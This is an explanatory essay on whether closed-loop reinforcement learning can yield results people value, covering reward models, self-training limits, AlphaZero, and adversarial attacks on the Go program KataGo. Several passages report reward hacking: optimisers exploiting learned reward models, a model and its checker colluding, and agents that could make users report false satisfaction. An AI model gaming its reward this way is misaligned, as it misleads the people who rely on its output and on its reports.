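# Can reinforcement learning in a closed loop, without contact with the real world, produce results people value?

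## What a closed loop is and what it is asked to produce

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that it tends to earn higher numbers later. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, control machines and answer questions in ordinary language. The number often depends on people or on measurements of the physical world. In a closed loop, it comes entirely from inside the computer: from the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs, a simulation, or the judgement of the model being trained. This kind of training can run day and night unattended, but researchers disagree about whether it can produce results that people value.

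### The parts of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent, the part that acts, and the room is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (65°F, say), takes an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward, here +1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. At first it is close to random, and the room swings between hot and cold. The learning algorithm then updates the policy towards actions that earned more reward, and over many attempts the agent learns to heat the room when it is cold.

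Formally, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which a reward function $r$ computes from the state and the action at that step. $T$ is the number of steps, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the histories that the policy and environment produce together. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent scores slightly higher by finishing sooner. The formula has no term for what people wanted. The 70°F target entered through $r$, which a person wrote, and if that person had written $r$ badly, the same algorithm would have pursued the bad target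 just as efficiently.

Language models fit this scheme with some changes. The state is a prompt, the action is the whole written answer, and the episode usually ends there. The model's behaviour is not random at the start, because pretraining has already taught it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The designer also has to decide where the reward will come from, since there is no room or game board to provide it.

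For some tasks, developers can use a verifier, which is a program that checks an output by fixed rules. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, the model earns a reward of 1 when its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the model earns 1 when the code passes a set of tests. No such program exists for "explain opportunity cost", because a good answer has to be clear and helpful as well as correct. For tasks like this, developers can ask people for ratings, often by showing them two answers and recording which one they prefer.

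Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the learned reward model, to predict them. The standard version gives each answer a score $r$ and puts the probability that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ at

$$P(i>j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

so that only the difference between the scores matters. Once trained, the reward model can rate any number of answers with no person present. It remains a frozen estimate of what some people preferred among some earlier answers, and a strong optimiser will find the places where the estimate is wrong. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert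 thinks over-optimisation of this kind unavoidable with a learned reward, and considers training on verifiable mathematics and code much more robust to it.

### Schaul's closed system

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines a closed system as one that changes over time with no inputs from outside and no outputs to the outside. The system contains an agent, which does have inputs and outputs. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance, either by watching it or by testing a copy of it. Because the system is closed, the observer's assessment cannot reach the agent. The agent has to learn from a proxy for that assessment, which the system computes itself, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul calls the process self-improvement if performance keeps rising and the agent's own outputs shape what it learns from next.

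Schaul's worked example is an imaginary system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The observer cares only whether the system has found a proof, but the agent never receives that signal. Instead, it earns +1 for each new machine-checked proof of a statement from a given collection, and it may write lemmas (intermediate results) and store them for later use. Ideally, the agent builds up lemmas until it can prove the hypothesis. But the proxy reward doesn't guarantee this, because the agent could keep proving easy statements and never get close to the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof checker removes most of the difficulty of getting trustworthy feedback.

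Schaul's claim is that an agent in a closed system can master any capability the observer wants if three conditions hold.

- Feedback has to be aligned, so that it favours what the observer would favour, and it has to stay aligned for the whole of training. It must also be informative: not too rare, too noisy or too late. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour in the light of feedback but has no way of correcting the feedback, so the burden falls on whoever sets the system up.
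- Coverage means that the agent's experience keeps reaching everything the observer cares about. Even a perfect critic cannot reward a good answer that the agent never tries.
- Scale means enough computing power and memory. Schaul expects this constraint to ease as hardware grows, and sets it aside.

He thinks no current way of training language models provides feedback good enough for this. Next-word prediction uses real text but only loosely matches what users need. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them opens the system. A stored reward model closes it again, but it can be exploited and is weak on answers unlike those it learned from. He is still optimistic, arguing that with broad data and a robust, aligned critic, only resources limit the improvement. He suggests that many small scored "language games" could do much to provide both. He also says that researchers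 have not yet found a successful recipe, and that people who build such a system in earnest will almost surely want to keep checking it and intervene.

This argument depends mostly on its conditions, and sceptics doubt one of them, that feedback stays aligned with the observer. Schaul establishes only that being closed does not in itself prevent a loop from succeeding. If a closed loop fails for reasons other than a shortage of computing power, the fault is in either its feedback or its coverage, and one can look for it.

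Later experience fits this reasonably well. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts the known failures into seven groups, and several of these are failures to meet Schaul's conditions. Models that train on their own synthetic data lose variety, which is a loss of coverage. Flawed self-ratings and the distortions from optimising against a proxy are failures of feedback. In one group, which has no counterpart in his list, the benchmarks and evaluators that act as the observer may not show whether a system has improved.

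### Two meanings of "closed loop"

Control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, studies much the same set-up under other names. Murphy notes that control theorists call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and work with costs instead of rewards. In their field, a closed loop is any system whose outputs return to it as inputs, so that it can adjust. A heater with a thermostat is closed-loop, while one on a timer is open-loop. Some writers on AI safety use the term in this sense when they propose limits on "closed-loop AI", meaning AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that includes a human.

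In the much narrower sense that matters here, a closed loop is training that takes in no new information from the outside world or from people once it has started. Lambert's thermostat is not closed in this sense, because every temperature reading is new information from the room, but it would be if it practised in a simulated room. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses "closed-loop self-improvement" in this narrower sense, for models that improve without true answers to learn from.

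### What gets in before the loop closes

The definition restricts only what enters after the loop starts, and a great deal can enter before then. Pretraining text contains facts, arguments and plenty of evidence about what people like and resent. A stored reward model reflects old human ratings. People also choose the rules of a game, and the rules of chess are well tested, because generations of players kept them for the quality of the games they produced.

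A simulator builds physics into the loop. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the programmer sets the strength of gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the length of the pole. The programmer also decides what counts as failure, such as a lean of more than 12 degrees. The agent gets no new observations of the world while it practises, but a simplified Newtonian mechanics determines how the cart and pole respond to each push.

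Closure therefore comes in degrees. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random parameters and no knowledge of each game except its rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Language models start with much more knowledge. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes models that write their own instructions and provide their own reward by grading their answers. *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the grading among a group of agents that propose, criticise and mark solutions.

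| System | Put in before training | Source of the reward | Where the reward can part from what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of chess, shogi or Go | The rules: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Hardly anywhere, if people want strong play |
| Language model with a proof checker | Pretraining text, the checker, a list of statements to prove | The checker accepts or rejects the proof | Valid proofs that interest nobody |
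| Self-judging language model | Pretraining text | The model's own verdict | Errors the model cannot recognise |
| Robot simulator | Equations of motion, physical constants, a definition of success | The simulated outcome | Real machines that behave differently |
| Agents scoring each other (CoMAS) | A pretrained model, 2,000 questions, a marking scheme | Another agent's mark from 1 to 3 | Mistakes that the agents share |

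The marking scheme in CoMAS shows how much such a loop can depend on the model it starts from. In the main experiments, four agents begin from the same small pretrained model and discuss questions in mathematics, coding and science. The solver and the critic compete for a single point, of which the solver earns $(\tau-1)/2$ for a mark of $\tau$ and the critic earns the rest. The agent that awards the mark earns 0 if the mark is readable and −1 if it is not, regardless of whether the mark is right. Any accuracy in the marks must therefore come from what the model already knew or from what it learns in the other two roles.

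### Better at something, and better at what people want

One question about any such loop is whether the agent gets better at anything. Xue and colleagues tested their agents on benchmarks separate from the training questions and found gains over untrained agents of up to 2.20 percentage points in the plain set-up, and up to 19.80 when the agents worked together in AutoGen, a framework for conversations between models. These are best cases, and the first is small. But people outside the loop had set the benchmark answers, so the gains don't just reflect agents rating one another highly.

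Other loops stall, as *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports for Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out which. A model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters. Without the true answers, it could not produce a training signal good enough to extend this improvement to puzzles with six to eight. A still smaller model often turned correct solutions into wrong ones while revising them. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to what training with true answers achieves, which suggests a threshold of ability that the much larger systems of 2026 may well exceed. The evidence for this is mixed, however, since other experiments have found self-improvement in models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters.

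The other question is whether the agent gets better at what people want. In the puzzles, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, so the only possible failure is a failure to improve. In chess the two questions are nearly the same, because people asked for a program that wins and the rules determine who won. For an essay or a piece of advice the answers can differ, because an agent can keep increasing its proxy reward for a long time while its readers think its work is getting worse. A stronger model or better-chosen tasks may help a loop that has stalled, but a loop that is improving at the wrong thing needs a different reward, and more computing power may only speed up that improvement.

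Sceptics argue that a system that generates its own training data has no internal criterion for telling good data from bad, since a text can be coherent and still false. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) makes the same criticism of systems that add a second model as a checker, arguing that the two models tend to develop tacit cooperation and reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways the observer does not want.

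The criterion for judging a model's output must be independent of the model, but it can be inside the machine. For example, people can install a proof checker or the rules of chess before the loop closes, and the agent cannot change either one to suit its preferences. If Schaul is right, the agent can then improve through practice far beyond its starting data, and people will value the results to the extent that the criterion matches what they value.

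## Where knowledge of human wants can come from

If nothing that happens during training depends on what people want, the trained system can hold no more information about what people want than it held at the start. This is a theorem with a short proof in information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. Sceptics of closed loops can cite it in their favour, but it restricts closed loops less than it first appears to.

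### The data processing argument

Let $V$ be what people want. Let $M_0$ be the whole system when the loop closes, including the model's parameters and any stored reward model, proof checker, simulator or set of rules, and let $M_t$ be the system after $t$ steps of training. The mutual information $I(V;M)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $M$ reduces uncertainty about $V$. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

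In a closed loop, $M_t$ results from $M_0$, a lot of computation, and perhaps some random numbers that have nothing to do with $V$. Someone who already knew $M_0$ would therefore learn nothing more about $V$ by inspecting $M_t$. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property, here $V \to M_0 \to M_t$, a Markov chain, and write the property as $I(V;M_t\mid M_0)=0$. The information that $M_0$ and $M_t$ jointly hold about $V$ can be split up in two ways, which must give the same total:

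$$I(V;M_0)+I(V;M_t\mid M_0)=I(V;M_t)+I(V;M_0\mid M_t)$$

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that

$$I(V;M_t)\le I(V;M_0)$$

This is the data processing inequality. The length of training and the size of the computer don't appear in it.

Suppose a person wants one of eight things, all equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which. Whatever the agent does, it has a 12.5% chance of serving the right want, however long it practices. If the person answers one yes-or-no question that divides the eight wants into two groups of four, the chance rises to 25%. Two more answers that each halve the remaining options would identify the want. Even an unreliable answer helps. If the first answer has a 90% chance of being correct, an agent that trusts it succeeds 22.5% of the time.

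If the agent starts with some knowledge, the theorem's limit on its success rate may be far above its initial rate. Suppose pretraining text has ruled out six of the eight wants, so that $M_0$ holds two bits about $V$. The system might still fail to use this information, pick among all eight at random, and succeed 1/8 of the time. A closed loop could in principle teach it to choose only between the remaining two. This would raise its success rate to 1/2 without violating the inequality, but no amount of further training could raise it above 1/2.

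The theorem also assumes that the loop is closed. A training process that runs unattended for weeks may still be open, because developers can add information about $V$ after a run ends. If they run a loop eight times and keep the run whose results they like best, their choice can convey up to three bits about $V$. If they look at the results and then rewrite the reward, they convey more.

The proof also holds if $V$ stands for a fact about the world, such as whether a new drug is safe. A closed loop can only work out the consequences of what its designers put into it, so it cannot find out the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

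### Computation is also scarce

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025) that the data processing inequality "means much less than meets the eye". In chess, the clearest case, the rules already determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows the rules has all the information, in the information-theoretic sense. But finding the best move takes a search that no computer could complete. Gwern describes how one could use Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to generate transcripts of games, then train a language model on them until it plays fast chess fairly well without any search. The transcripts add no information to the rules, but they give the model the results of computation that it would otherwise have had to do. AlphaZero's self-play can be understood in the same way.

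Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure what such a system gains. They point out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, the megabytes that AlphaZero stores in its parameters add nothing to the short program that produced them. For an observer who can compute only for a limited time $T$, they look for the program $P$ that runs within that time and gives the shortest total description of some data $X$:

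$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of additional bits needed to encode the data given the program's predictions. The data's epiplexity is the length of the winning program. It represents the structure that a limited observer can learn, while the second term represents what still looks random to that observer.

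Their experiments with cellular automata show how much the result depends on the computation. A cellular automaton is a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rules 15, 30 and 54 are all tiny programs of nearly the same length, but they gave very different results. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern with little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, as though its output were noise. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power and extracted a great deal of structure.

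A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits. Finzi and colleagues also prove that an observer who can only run reasonably fast programs finds almost $n-k$ bits more randomness in the string than in the seed, while an observer with unlimited computing power finds no more. The extra randomness is useless for learning, but it shows that "computation cannot create information" is false for limited observers, at least for one natural meaning of information.

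The inequality for $V$ still holds despite this. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity does not indicate whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. Rule 54 produces plenty of structure, but none of it concerns what anyone wants. Computation helps in chess because the designers have already connected the program to human wants by making winning its objective.

Gwern similarly points out that a language model's average output may be worthless as training data, but a person who picks one output from 1,024 can add up to ten bits of information. If the model picks the output itself, the choice adds no information about $V$. Selection by the model may still be useful, because the model may recognise a good answer much more often than it produces one.

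### Training on one's own best answers

Solving a sudoku is hard, but checking a completed one takes a minute. When answers are easier to judge than to produce, a model can write many, judge them, and train on those it judges best. The aim is for its first attempt to be as good as the answer it previously had to pick from many.

Take a model that answers a certain kind of question correctly 10% of the time, and let it write 16 independent answers to each question. A perfect judge finds a correct answer whenever there is one, which happens with probability

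$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 0.81$$

If the model then learns to give the chosen answer straight away, its success rate rises from 10% to about 81%. No outside information was added, but the judge must have contained a great deal of information from the start.

Now suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and also 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 10 are correct and 90 are wrong, so the judge accepts 9 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. If the model picks at random from the accepted answers, it is right only a third of the time. With 16 answers, the judge nearly always accepts at least one, so the success rate is about 33%, and writing 16,000 answers would barely improve it. If the judge accepted only 2% of wrong answers, the success rate with 16 answers would be about 70%.

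Whether a second round of training helps depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If its mistakes are independent each time it reads an answer, every round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5, because the judge is 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. With plenty of answers to filter, the success rate would rise from 10% to 33% after one round, 69% after two and 91% after three. But if the judge accepts the same wrong answers every time, the second round doesn't help, because the model already gives only answers that the judge accepts.

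Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give this kind of training a theory and call it sharpening. They start from the puzzle that the data processing inequality raises: self-training cannot create information, so why should it help? Their answer is that models contain "hidden knowledge" which is difficult to get out. They define a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$, a score that the model alone computes for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Sharpening is any process that moves the model towards the answers with the highest scores:

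$$\hat\pi(x)\approx\arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$$

For their proofs they use the simplest possible score, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer.

A model can fail to find the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it begins with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A there are two equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer beginning with A has a probability of 30%. After B there is only one, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A program that always takes the most likely next word will begin with A and miss the most probable answer. For long answers, finding the most probable one is intractable in the worst case, although computing the probability of any given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues prove that the word-by-word method is certain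 to find the most probable answer once that answer's probability is above one half, so training only has to raise it past that level.

How much work this takes depends on how often the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ already produces its best answer $y^\star(x)$. The relevant quantity is the average

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the model gives its best answer once in a thousand attempts, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs more samples as $C_{\text{cov}}$ grows. This result quantifies part of Schaul's coverage condition. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid this requirement if the model family has a favourable structure.

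In experiments with seven models and six tasks, picking the answer a model rated most probable out of 50 often beat the usual word-by-word method. Fine-tuning some of the models on these picks gave much of the same benefit without the repeated sampling. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes a model's confidence goes with quality. That held for many of these tasks, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, and training a confidently wrong model this way makes it wrong more consistently. The most probable version of an essay or a poem may also just be the most conventional one.

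### How soon the gains run out

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models could gain by judging their own work. Their central quantity is the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f\text{ after filtering by }g\big)-J(f)$$

$J$ is the average true score of the answers, $f$ is the model that writes them and $g$ is the model that judges them. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. In the example with the first imperfect judge, the gap is 33 − 10 = 23 percentage points. The researchers had each model write 128 answers to every question and used the true answers only to measure the result.

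The smallest models in the study got some school mathematics answers right, but almost no method of judging answers helped them improve. With suitable methods, larger models achieved a larger share of the improvement still possible for them. When one model judged another's answers, the gain from judging was larger with a stronger judge, but it shrank when the model writing the answers was stronger, because its mistakes were harder to spot.

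Questions of fact gave a very different result. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest model in one family was right about 41% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own judgement changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same was true of the smaller models. Checking an answer to a question like this takes the same knowledge as giving it. This result is the closest to the problem of human wants, because whether a particular traveller prefers the aisle seat is also a fact that a model has to learn. A model that has never come across it cannot work it out by thinking harder about its own guesses.

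A model may fail to improve itself on a task whose answers are easy to check in theory if it has not learned to check them. On four-by-four sudokus, a model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% at first, and filtering added 17 points. A model of the same family with 7 billion parameters gained nothing, apparently because it could not check a grid reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data contained examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudokus.

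They then repeated the cycle of writing, judging and training. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to be right at the first attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts, so their answers had become less varied. Song and colleagues think that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. This resembles the judge that accepts the same wrong answers every time. Some of the early improvement came from smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from better reasoning.

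Around the end of 2023, a commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, a LessWrong post about what language models could borrow from DeepMind's Go programs, granted that a model that only rethinks what it already knows can improve only so much, but saw no reason why the limit should be low in practice. The commenter proposed that the model practise recovering from mistakes by planting an error in a valid chain of reasoning, trying to find and repair it, and then comparing the repair with the original. This should work as long as recognising a good output is easier than producing one.

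Gwern replied that such gains were real but had always run out after two or three rounds. "There cannot be any ChatGPT-Zero as currently constituted", he wrote, meaning a language model that improves through self-play as AlphaZero did. A model that has learned to produce only outputs it considers good can no longer tell which are better, and further training then stalls or degrades it. Gwern thought such training lacked the active selection of new data, which a game program does automatically when it searches through possible moves. He made an exception for a few abstract fields such as theorem proving.

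The commenters did agree that in a more extreme version, where a language model starts from random parameters and never sees any human text or judgement, the results would not be useful or meaningful to people. Even the commenter who had defended the idea in principle, because evolution had produced human beings from scratch, accepted this. The data processing argument gives the same conclusion when $I(V;M_0)$ is close to zero.

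Later evidence supports Gwern where the model has only its own judgement to learn from. *Mind the Gap* found the same limit of two or three rounds at every model size tested. Its experiments are not decisive, because the models date from 2024 and judged each answer only once. Requiring an answer to pass two different kinds of self-judgement often raised the gap, which suggests that the limit was partly due to the quality of the judging and that better judging could raise it.

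The evidence from mathematics points the other way. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. That system checked the proofs, so AlphaProof never had to rely on its own judgment of them. This falls within Gwern's exception, but the exception has turned out to be large. Language models have increasingly learned programming from the results of running their code, and Gwern's 2025 essay describes reasoning models that try many solutions until one is right, producing training data for later models. The first commenter was right that a bounded gain can be big, at least where something other than the model determines what is correct.

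Gwern's other prediction, that continued self-training might degrade the model, does not hold in general either. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, studied a generator that must keep producing new, valid strings of an unknown language. An adversary shows the generator genuine examples mixed with the generator's own earlier outputs, including the faulty ones. The strictest definition of success requires the generator to succeed after a fixed number of distinct examples, whichever language it faces. Under that definition, any task that is possible without the replayed outputs remains possible with them. Under a looser definition, where the number may depend on the language, a generator can master some collections of languages from genuine examples alone, but not when its own outputs are mixed in. Whether self-training does lasting damage therefore depends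 on the task. However, the adversary in this model may keep supplying genuine examples, and a closed loop has no such supply.

### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think that the most capable agents will need contact with the real world. Silver was the first author of the AlphaZero paper and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so neither doubts what self-play can do. But they note that such game-playing agents never moved from simulations with one precise reward to a world with many ill-defined ones. They warn that without contact with reality, even a sophisticated agent "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". For example, an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and people got beyond such explanations by running experiments.

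Silver and Sutton are almost as critical of human ratings. An expert who rates a health plan after reading it is judging it before anyone has tried it. They call this prejudgement, and argue that an agent trained on it cannot discover strategies the expert fails to appreciate. They want rewards based on measured consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. People can supply these too. Someone who has eaten a cake and reports that it was tasty gives the agent better evidence than an expert who has only read the recipe.

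This proposal brings in new information about the world, but only some of it concerns human wants. A heart-rate monitor can show whether an exercise plan is working, but not whether the user would rather have a free evening. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit and likes, which an agent could raise in ways that people would resent. They deal with this by letting the user's goal determine which signals count. If a user asks to get fitter, the system might base its reward on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture as the user reports being more or less satisfied. In effect, an outer loop learns from people what to aim for, and an inner loop learns from measurements how to achieve it. The outer loop is still exposed to reward hacking, since an agent might learn to make users report satisfaction whether or not they are satisfied, and the paper only sketches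 how to correct such faults.

Silver and Sutton expect that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of autonomous learning in this way. This is plausible because, in the example of the eight wants, three reliable answers are enough to identify the right want, while learning to satisfy it may take millions of attempts. If those attempts need no new facts about the world, they can happen in a closed loop after the three answers.

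The data processing argument proves that the loop cannot supply the three answers. The loop also cannot keep up when people change their minds, because a want formed after the loop closes is new information. But the argument does not limit how much better an agent can become at satisfying wants that its designers, rules or pretraining text have already conveyed.

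## Loops scored by exact rules: games, proofs and programs

Backgammon has short rules that determine who wins each game. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used them to train a program called TD-Gammon, which he described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). A neural network estimated each side's chances from a given position. The program played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the position it rated highest. After each move it shifted its estimate for the earlier position a little towards its estimate for the later one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. If the network gave White a 50% chance before a roll and 60% after it, the first estimate went up slightly. Only the final result came from outside the network's estimates, but over many games it affected the estimates for earlier and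 earlier positions, back to the first moves.

Starting from random parameters and a plain description of the board, the network became about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on the moves of experts. He then gave the network some of Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as measures of how well a side is blocking its opponent. After 1.5 million games, this version finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games.

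For years nobody got results this good from self-play in chess or Go. The dice in backgammon may have been part of the reason. They push the game into positions that neither side would have chosen, so the program sees a wide range of positions, which provides some of what Schaul calls coverage. Without dice, a program that always plays the move it rates highest can repeat the same few games indefinitely.

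### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero gets its variety, and most of its improvement, from a tree search. Its network has parameters $\theta$ and produces two things for any position $s$: a list $p$ of probabilities, one for each legal move, and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation walks down the tree of possible games, and at every position it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

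$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\;p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times they tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the balance between the two parts. The search therefore favors a move if it has worked well so far, or if the network assigns it a high probability and few simulations have tried it. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages of all the moves that led there.

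The search then turns the visit counts into probabilities $\pi$. If 560 of the 800 simulations began with one move, that move has a probability of about 0.7. The program can draw its actual move from these probabilities, and it adds random noise to $p$ at the start of each search so that unlikely moves sometimes get a try. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

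$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted $v=0.2$ and the player went on to win, the term is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. If the search gave three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network gave them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the term is about 0.99. An exact match would lower it to 0.80. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant $c$. It discourages extreme parameters, which tend to fit chance details of particular games.

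So the network learns to guess instantly what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds better moves again. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, gives an idea of how much the search contributes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 and its network without search 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.

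Song and colleagues saw this same gap between producing and judging close within two or three rounds in language models. In AlphaZero the gap keeps reopening, because the search uses the rules to work out the consequences of moves, and the result of every finished game corrects the network regardless of what it had predicted.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the self-play. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the program Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match against it won 28 games and drew 72. AlphaZero also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40 at Go. Critics complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, which had a fixed minute for every move and no library of openings. The final version of the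 paper, published in *Science* in 2018, reports a fairer match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

The rules of chess, shogi and Go gave AlphaZero a complete and correct reward, because every game ended in a result and the program could legally raise its score only by winning more. People cared about AlphaZero's success because they already valued these games. It could have mastered a board game with randomly generated rules in the same way, but nobody would have watched. Professionals later studied AlphaZero's games for ideas.

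### Positions that self-play never reaches

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by a similar kind of self-play and plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's network frozen and let the adversary consult it during search to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it plays badly enough for amateurs to beat it.

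In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. In one of its methods, the adversary makes a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and the capture decides the game. People can learn this method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a KataGo-based program on a public server.

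The feedback was correct in this case, since the result $z$ would have penalized KataGo for losing the ring if the ring had come up often enough in training. It rarely did, because both players were copies of the same network. A copy that hasn't learned that the ring is vulnerable is unlikely to attack it, so the other copy never learns to defend it. In theory, self-play in a two-player game can converge on an unbeatable strategy, but Go has far too many positions for any real training run to get there.

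An earlier attack tricked KataGo into ending games too soon. The games were scored under a convention that suits computers, in which dead stones stay on the board unless someone captures them. Human players would have removed the dead stones and declared KataGo the winner. Some Go players dismissed these wins as a technicality, which was partly fair. Even in Go, people had to choose between versions of the rules, and the version used in the loop differed slightly from the one human players had in mind.

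*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three defences. KataGo's developers had already added hand-made ring positions to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat the updated version in 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness lay in the architecture, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

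The defences stopped the attacks that the developers already knew about, but it seems to be an open question whether the networks of 2026 would survive an attacker trained specifically against them. The remaining weakness hardly matters to people who want a training partner or an analysis of their games, but it would matter a great deal in a program whose opponents are free to search for its mistakes. Go ought to be one of the easier places to fix such a weakness, since the rules are exact and generating new games takes only computing time.

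### A proof as a game

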